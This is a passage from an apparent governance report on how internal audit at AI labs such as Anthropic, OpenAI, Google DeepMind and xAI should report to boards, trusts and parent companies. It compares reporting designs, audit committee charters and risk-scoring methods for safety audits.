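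That last point may change if OpenAI lists its shares. In June 2026 it said it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus but had not decided when to go ahead, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The New York Stock Exchange would require OpenAI to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq would not.

### Three places the reporting line could lead

A lab like Anthropic or OpenAI could have its chief audit executive report only to the company's board. It could keep that reporting line and also give the executive a right of direct access to the trust or foundation. Or it could have internal audit report to the trust or foundation itself.

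| Matter | Company's board only | Company's board, with direct access | Trust or foundation itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Audit committee decides | Audit committee decides after notifying the controlling body | Controlling body decides |
| Budget | Audit committee approves it | Controlling body also sees the auditors' original request | Controlling body approves it, but the company may have to pay |
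| Confidentiality | Findings stay in the company | Serious findings leave, under agreed rules | All findings leave |
| Directors' duties | Directors control the auditors they rely on | The same, but directors can't keep a finding to themselves | Directors rely on auditors they don't control |
| Founders who also manage | Weak if founders choose the committee's members | Stronger, if founders can't easily overrule the controlling body | Strongest on paper, but founders have most reason to resist it |

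#### Appointment and removal

At Anthropic, having internal audit report only to the company's board may work better than it sounds. Dario and Daniela Amodei are executives, so they can't sit on the audit committee, and the trust elected most of the other directors. If those directors make up most of the committee, a chief executive who wants to remove the chief audit executive has to persuade people whom the founders can't vote out.

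The decision on the chief audit executive's future should stay with the audit committee, because the full board is less reliable. One of the trust's four board seats became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October, according to loops. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others. Under the rules before the listing, the chief executive would normally have broken a tie, so an evenly split board could have left the decision to the person the auditors had criticised.

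Direct access to the trustees would add a modest protection. The audit committee could give them 30 days' notice before removing the chief audit executive, explain why, and let them hear the executive's side. The trustees couldn't veto the decision, but the committee would know that the trustees could replace most of its members. Having the trustees appoint the chief audit executive themselves seems less practical, because at least two of them run other organisations and reviewing an auditor's plan, budget and performance takes regular work.

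At OpenAI, many of the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's board. If a chief audit executive thought the company's directors had ignored a finding and appealed to the Foundation, the appeal would go to many of the same people. The chief audit executive should therefore have a right of access to the directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, Kolter and Christiano. Moving the whole reporting line to the Foundation would change less than it appears to, because the directors on both boards could outvote those two.

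#### Budget

A chief audit executive who reported to Anthropic's trust would still depend on the company for money, because the trust's share has no economic rights and so brings in no dividends that could pay for auditors. The OpenAI Foundation is better placed because its stake in the company is worth a great deal, though it may have to sell some to raise cash. It could pay for safety audits and leave other audits to the company. The IIA notes that an outside authority that funds a public body's internal audit may also require the final audit reports, and the Foundation could ask for the same.

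The directors' duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions could help OpenAI's auditors too, but it is unclear which decisions count as safety decisions. Suppose the finance chief wants to save $2 million by dropping an audit of how staff test models. The directors could count the saving to shareholders in favour of the cut if this is an ordinary budget decision, but not if it is a safety decision. The company could settle this in advance by stating in the internal audit charter that cuts to safety audits are safety decisions.

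#### Confidentiality

Standard 5.2 bars internal auditors from disclosing confidential information to unauthorised parties unless they have a legal or professional responsibility to do so. A chief audit executive who phoned a trustee about a serious finding might therefore break the profession's rules. The charter should name the people the auditors may contact and the kinds of finding they may share. The dispute over what Tomek Korbak told METR shows how badly such contacts can turn out when an employee and a company later disagree about them.

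Anthropic's listing also means that news of a serious security failure could move its share price. The trustees would have to keep such news secret and avoid trading on it, as directors do. Five trustees can manage that, but if every audit report went to the trust, they would hold a lot of sensitive material about model security that they rarely needed.

At OpenAI, Kolter already receives "all director information regarding safety and security", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). That presumably includes an audit finding in the company's board papers, but it might not include a warning the chief audit executive gives the audit committee's chair by phone. OpenAI could close this gap by treating every safety finding as director information, whoever hears it first.

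#### Directors' duties

A company's directors remain responsible for overseeing it even if another body elected them. If internal audit reported only to a trust or foundation, the directors would have to rely on auditors whose plan they didn't approve and whose head they couldn't replace. They might learn about a fault in the company's accounts only after the trustees had discussed it. A cautious board would probably hire a second audit team, which would be expensive and would let managers play the two teams off against each other.

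Anthropic's directors and trustees may also want different things from an audit. The directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, while the trustees have no financial stake. The trustees could spend most of the audit budget on model safety and leave too little for the accounts, which a listed company's audit committee can't neglect.

For both labs, the best of the three designs is probably a functional line to the company's audit committee, with a right of direct access to the controlling body. The right should cover a short list of events: a serious safety finding that the directors haven't acted on, a large cut to the audit budget, and the removal of the chief audit executive. Without a list, the chief audit executive would have to decide each time whether to bypass the directors, and would probably rarely dare to.

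### When the founders both manage and control

Independent reporting lines are hardest to maintain when the people who run a company also hold most of its votes. Suppose auditors at a lab with Anthropic's structure find that the chief executive, a founder, approved a release before staff had finished a security fix that company policy required. The chief audit executive reports administratively to that chief executive. Another founder chairs the board, and the founders together choose three of its seven members.

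The audit committee can still act if most of its members were elected by the trust. If the committee hesitates, the auditors can also go to the trustees, provided they have a right of direct access. The chief executive could try to have the trust overruled, but would need the support of most of the seven founders and, if Mowshowitz is right, of the employees too. At a listed company, it would be hard to do this secretly to suppress an audit finding.

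A lab with no trust above it and a founder who holds most of the votes is in a much weaker position. The founder can replace any director, including every member of the audit committee. The founder is also the controlling body, so direct access to that body would mean access to the founder, and reporting to it would put the auditors entirely under the person they most need to be able to criticise. The IIA's definition doesn't rule this out, because "board" can refer to the head of the organisation where no higher body exists.

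The chief audit executive would then have to look for safeguards. The IIA suggests that public bodies with similar problems use an audit committee made up of members of the public who are independent of management. A founder could appoint such a committee and promise in the company's founding documents to publish the reasons before removing any member. This would make interference embarrassing but would not prevent it. A board that a founder controls should tell investors and regulators that its internal auditors depend on one person's goodwill. Investors and regulators should then give more weight to outside audits.

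### Does a public benefit purpose widen what auditors should examine?

The IIA doesn't require internal auditors to check whether a company benefits humanity, even if that is part of its legal purpose. It says that internal auditing helps an organisation serve the public interest, but that its primary function is to strengthen governance, risk management and controls. The board sets the scope of internal auditing in the charter, so a public benefit corporation could limit its auditors to the accounts and still conform with the Standards.

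That would waste much of their value. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance several interests, and they can't do so if their board papers cover only one. Suppose the paper for a planned release has ten pages on revenue and one sentence on people outside the company who might be harmed. Auditors could report that the directors lacked the information to strike the balance the law requires, without having to say whether the release was right.

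Auditors would struggle to judge the balance itself. An audit needs criteria, and two auditors applying "the long-term benefit of humanity" could not expect to agree. The company's specific promises are much easier to test, such as a commitment to finish certain safety tests before a release or to share its research on a particular risk. However, a company can make its audits easier to pass by promising less, so the auditors should tell the board when management drops or softens a promise.

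Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated benefit, but by default it doesn't have to get an outside opinion on the report. Internal auditors could also check the report's figures and ask what management left out. The check would be useful because members of the public, who are supposed to benefit, can't sue the directors for striking the wrong balance; only shareholders with a large enough holding can.

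OpenAI's agreement with the states allows a more specific test because it requires directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. The auditors could read the board papers and minutes for each delayed or disputed release and look for sales forecasts, competitors' launch dates or the expected effect on the company's valuation. Finding them wouldn't prove that the directors broke the rule, but the auditors could ask why they were included. Managers would soon learn to leave such figures out, so the auditors would also need to ask the directors what they had discussed before the meeting.

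## Who audits an AI lab owned by a larger company?

Google DeepMind, xAI and the AI units at Meta and Microsoft belong to larger companies, with no nonprofit or trust above them. Each parent also sells advertising, software or rocket launches, and its internal auditors cover all of its businesses. The chief audit executive answers to the parent's audit committee, which has to divide its time between the lab and businesses that may earn far more.

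### How group internal audit works

In the simplest form of group internal audit, all the auditors work for the parent. Suppose a company owns a cloud business, an online shop and an AI lab. The chief audit executive draws up one plan for all three, and the parent's audit committee approves it. A team spends six weeks at the lab testing who can copy its models. The team reports its findings to the lab's managers and to the chief audit executive, who decides which are serious enough to take to the committee.

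A group can also put a local head of audit in a subsidiary. That person works there all year and has two functional reporting lines, one to the group's chief audit executive and one to the subsidiary's own board. If either pressures the auditor, the auditor can go to the other, but the two may want different audits.

The Basel Committee accepts both arrangements for banks. Under its Principle 14, the board of each bank in a group can give the bank its own internal auditors, who are accountable to that board and also report to the group's head of internal audit. Otherwise, the group's auditors must do enough work at the bank for its directors to meet their own legal responsibilities. Either way, the bank's directors remain responsible for making sure the auditing is effective.

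The parent still has most of the power. Its head of internal audit sets the strategy and methods for the whole group and, after consulting the subsidiaries' boards, decides how to organise their auditors. The group's auditors also determine the scope of the work, though they should use local knowledge and comply with local law. Neither Principle 14 nor the IIA's advice to document the structure settles who prevails when a subsidiary's board wants an audit that the group considers a waste of money, or who may dismiss the local head of audit.

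### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The table compares the four parent companies using Alphabet's *Audit Committee* charter, Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025), Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) and SpaceX's *Audit Committee Charter* (2026).

| Parent | Who oversees internal audit | Committee's say over the chief audit executive's job | Who oversees AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
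| Alphabet | Audit Committee | Reviews the appointment | No committee by name |
| Meta | Audit & Privacy Committee | Reviews the process of appointment or replacement | The same committee, for product compliance |
| Microsoft | Audit Committee | Not specified | The full board for strategy, another committee for governance and regulation |
| SpaceX | Audit Committee | Not specified | The same committee, as part of risk management |

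None of the three charters clearly gives the committee the power to authorise the chief audit executive's appointment and removal, which the IIA considers essential. A committee that "reviews" an appointment may hear about it only after management has made its choice. In practice the committees may do more, since Alphabet and Meta both describe their lists of duties as a guide. All three charters provide for separate meetings with internal audit, and at Alphabet the committee's chair meets the head of internal audit at least once a quarter.

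Alphabet's audit committee oversees risks in finance, operations and infrastructure. Most other risks fall to a Risk and Compliance Committee, which the board established in October 2025, as it had agreed to do in a shareholder settlement earlier that year. Alphabet (2026) told shareholders that this committee would specialise in regulatory and operational risks. Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, but does not mention AI or internal audit. A dangerous model would presumably count as an operational risk.

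The same three directors sit on both committees, so a finding about DeepMind is unlikely to get lost between them. But the second committee adds no expertise, and the directors now have two sets of papers to read.

Some Alphabet shareholders had been asking for clearer oversight for years. In 2023 a proposal prompted partly by doubts about the audit committee's ability to oversee risks from AI received 8.4% of the vote, according to the investor coalition ICCR (2023). That figure probably understates support among other shareholders, because Alphabet's founders hold roughly half of the votes. A later proposal, set out in the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), asked the board to add AI to the audit committee's charter. In 2026 the Canadian shareholder group SHARE was still calling for a formal mandate.

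Meta names AI in its committee's duties, though it has narrowed the wording. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) included "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation" in the committee's work on product compliance. That committee's successor, the Audit & Privacy Committee, oversees product compliance "in respect of" generative AI, among other subjects. A model that staff use only inside the company might not count as a product.

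Meta also has a risk and strategy committee, which was still in place in April 2026 (Meta, 2026). It would be poorly suited to overseeing internal audit. Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) doesn't require members to be independent, so the chief executive could sit on the committee, and one of the committee's tasks is to advise on balancing growth against risk.

Microsoft divides oversight most widely. If its auditors found that a team had released a model without the review that company policy requires, the audit committee would control the auditors, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee would oversee the policy that the team broke, and the full board would oversee AI strategy. In fiscal year 2025 the audit committee met eight times and the policy committee four, and John Stanton was the only director on both. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft taps Stripe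 co-founder John Collison for its board*, reports that Hugh Johnston, who chairs the audit committee, and Reid Hoffman, who sat on the policy committee in 2025, will leave the board in December.

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, gives its audit committee the clearest remit. The committee oversees risk management "including data privacy, data security and artificial intelligence". It also discusses the audit plan with the head of internal audit, and whether internal audit has adequate resources. An auditor with a finding about xAI therefore knows to take it to this committee.

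Two of the four labs began as separate companies. Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and later merged it with its own AI researchers to form Google DeepMind. xAI was part of X.AI Holdings Corp. when SpaceX acquired it, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A subsidiary has directors, but the parent company chooses them and can fill the board with its own employees. Meta's and Microsoft's AI units appear to be divisions of their parents, with no directors of their own.

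### Independent of the lab but far from the work

Group auditors work for the parent company, so they can criticise a lab's head of research without depending on that person for promotion. The lab's managers can't cut the audit budget, and a large parent can afford specialists that a lab of 800 people might not hire. Group auditors can also compare the lab with the rest of the company. If the cloud business records every time someone copies customer data, they can ask why the lab doesn't record every time someone copies its models.

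An audit team from the parent company that visits the lab for six weeks has to rely on the lab's staff to explain what it is looking at. By the time the auditors understand which test results matter, they may have to leave to audit another of the parent's businesses. An auditor based at the lab might hear engineers complain at lunch about a rushed test, and could then follow up on a problem that a document request would not have revealed.

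The group auditor's independence from the lab's managers also doesn't help when the pressure comes from the parent's chief executive, who is the auditor's administrative superior. Suppose the chief executive has promised investors that the lab's next model will be in the company's products by June, and the lab's managers want another month of tests. A local head of audit who reports to a separate lab board would be better placed to report this pressure, if that board had directors whom the chief executive couldn't easily replace.

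### How a lab falls off the audit plan

Auditors can't examine everything every year, so they rank possible audits by risk. A common method is to score how likely a problem is and how much harm it would do, each from 1 to 5, and multiply the two scores. In this invented example, the group has the resources for three audits, and the lab earns 1% of the group's revenue.

| Area | Likelihood | Harm to the group | Score | Harm to others | Revised score |
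|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud outages | 3 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Advertising bills | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Foreign taxes | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Office purchasing | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| The lab's safety tests | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 15 |

The first score counts only harm to the group. The lab's safety tests rank last, behind office purchasing, because losing the whole lab would barely affect the company's accounts. The revised score multiplies likelihood by the greater of two harms, to the group or to others. This moves the safety tests to the top and drops the audit of foreign taxes from the plan.

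In this example, the auditors applied a reasonable method, the committee approved the resulting plan, and nobody tried to protect the lab. An outside assessor might well find nothing wrong with how the year's audits were planned.

The result depends heavily on how much weight the auditors give to harm to others. If they gave it only 10%, the lab's score would rise from 6 to 6.9, and the lab would still come last. The method also underrates rare disasters. If the auditors scored the likelihood of a serious failure in the safety tests as 1, or very unlikely, the revised score would fall to 5, although the worst case could be thousands of times worse than an outage. A simple remedy is to audit, at least once a year, every area that scores 5 for harm to others, whatever its total score.

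Harm to others counts for very little at a company this size, even though victims sue and regulators impose fines. SHARE cites a $68 million settlement over claims that Google's voice assistant recorded private conversations, an amount equal to less than two hours of Alphabet's revenue. Lawsuits also wouldn't make a company pay for all the harm from a catastrophe, since it can't pay out more than it has.

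xAI shows how much the choice of measure matters in a real group. SpaceX's AI unit, which also contains the social network X, generated $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). That was about 17% of the $4.69 billion in total revenue reported in Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). But AI took $7.72 billion of the company's $10.1 billion in capital spending that quarter, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Auditors who ranked units by spending would put AI first. They might then spend their time on construction contracts for data centres, though, and still not look at how xAI tests its models.

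### A local audit head, a lab board or a direct line

Alphabet says its internal audit function has a group of auditors who specialise in cybersecurity and independently test the company's controls. A parent company could set up a similar team for its AI lab, with a head who works at the lab full time and a fixed share of the audit budget, so that audits of the lab don't have to compete with audits of foreign taxes for funding every year. This would bring the auditors closer to the lab's work and probably improve their competence more than any change in reporting lines.

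The parent could bar members of the audit team from taking jobs at the lab for two years after they leave the team, so that the team doesn't become a training ground for the lab. Rotating them back to head office is harder, because few auditors can read a model's test logs, and the parent would keep losing what they had learned if it moved them every two years.

The local head of audit also needs protection, because the IIA's rules on removal cover only the chief audit executive. The parent's audit committee should have to approve the local head's dismissal too.

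A separate board for the lab, with outside directors, would go further. Its members would focus on one business and could insist on an audit that the parent group considered minor. This is close to the Basel Committee's first option, which works for banks partly because a bank's directors have to satisfy its supervisor as well as its owner. An AI lab's directors would have to satisfy only the owner, who could replace them at any time. In Delaware, directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are generally expected to run it for the parent's benefit, so they might struggle to justify an expensive audit that mostly benefited the public. They could justify it more easily if the lab were a public benefit corporation.

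A parent company may also refuse to give up control. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had tried for years to win more autonomous governance from Google and failed. Google's reluctance is understandable, since it was paying for the research. An independent reporting line for internal audit would be a much smaller concession than the autonomy DeepMind wanted, and a parent might grant it.

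**The simplest remedy is to give the local head of audit direct access to the parent's audit committee.** Without it, a finding about a skipped safety test goes to the parent's chief audit executive, who may have 150 other reports to summarise for a two-hour meeting. The local head should be able to send a serious safety finding to the committee's chair on the same day. At Microsoft, the finding should also go to the policy committee, which oversees AI governance. At Alphabet, it would only need to go to Roger Ferguson, who chairs both committees.

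A dedicated audit team with direct access and a plan that scores harm to others seems the best combination for most large parents. It requires no new company and no change in who controls the lab. A lab board is worth adding where the lab is already a separate company, but only if the parent publicly commits to leaving the outside directors in place for a fixed term.

### When one person controls the parent

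All of these remedies assume that the parent's audit committee can stand up to its chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive is also its chairman, but its shares carry equal votes, so no single person can decide who sits on the board. At SpaceX, Elon Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and was due to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the company's listing in June 2026. He can decide who fills every seat on the board, which can replace any member of the audit committee.

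Nasdaq still requires the committee's members to be independent, but its definition mainly covers jobs, fees and family ties. Roelof Botha, who joined the committee in June, was PayPal's finance chief when Musk ran it more than two decades ago, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026). Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists* reports that Steve Jurvetson, a former Tesla director with longstanding ties to Musk's network, was also expected to serve. Although such directors may know better than a stranger how to give Musk unwelcome news, an auditor thinking of reporting that Musk had overruled xAI's safety staff would probably not be reassured by their ties to him.

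CII (2026), an association of institutional investors, objects that the extra votes attached to SpaceX's Class B shares never expire. It wants companies to move to one vote per share within seven years of listing. That would eventually make the committee more secure, but xAI will release many models in that time.

Neither a lab board nor direct access to the parent's committee would help much at SpaceX in the meantime. A dedicated audit team would still be useful, since the chief executive would want to know about many failures. Protection against the other failures has to come from outside the company.

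Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, has such protection. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated the company's privacy practices and imposed an order that took effect in 2020. The charter of Meta's Audit & Privacy Committee now reflects that order. The committee approves or rejects management's choice of the officers who run the privacy programme, and only a majority of the committee can remove them. The same rules apply to the outside assessor who reviews the programme, and the committee meets the assessor every quarter without management present. The board can't appoint or remove a member of the committee unless another committee recommends it.

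Meta's privacy officers therefore have firmer protection than its chief audit executive, whose appointment and replacement the committee only has to review. Zuckerberg could still vote the directors off the board at an annual meeting, but he would have to do it publicly and under FTC oversight. A regulator could impose the same terms for the head of audit at an AI lab, and a founder who wanted outsiders to trust the lab's audits could agree to them without waiting for an investigation.
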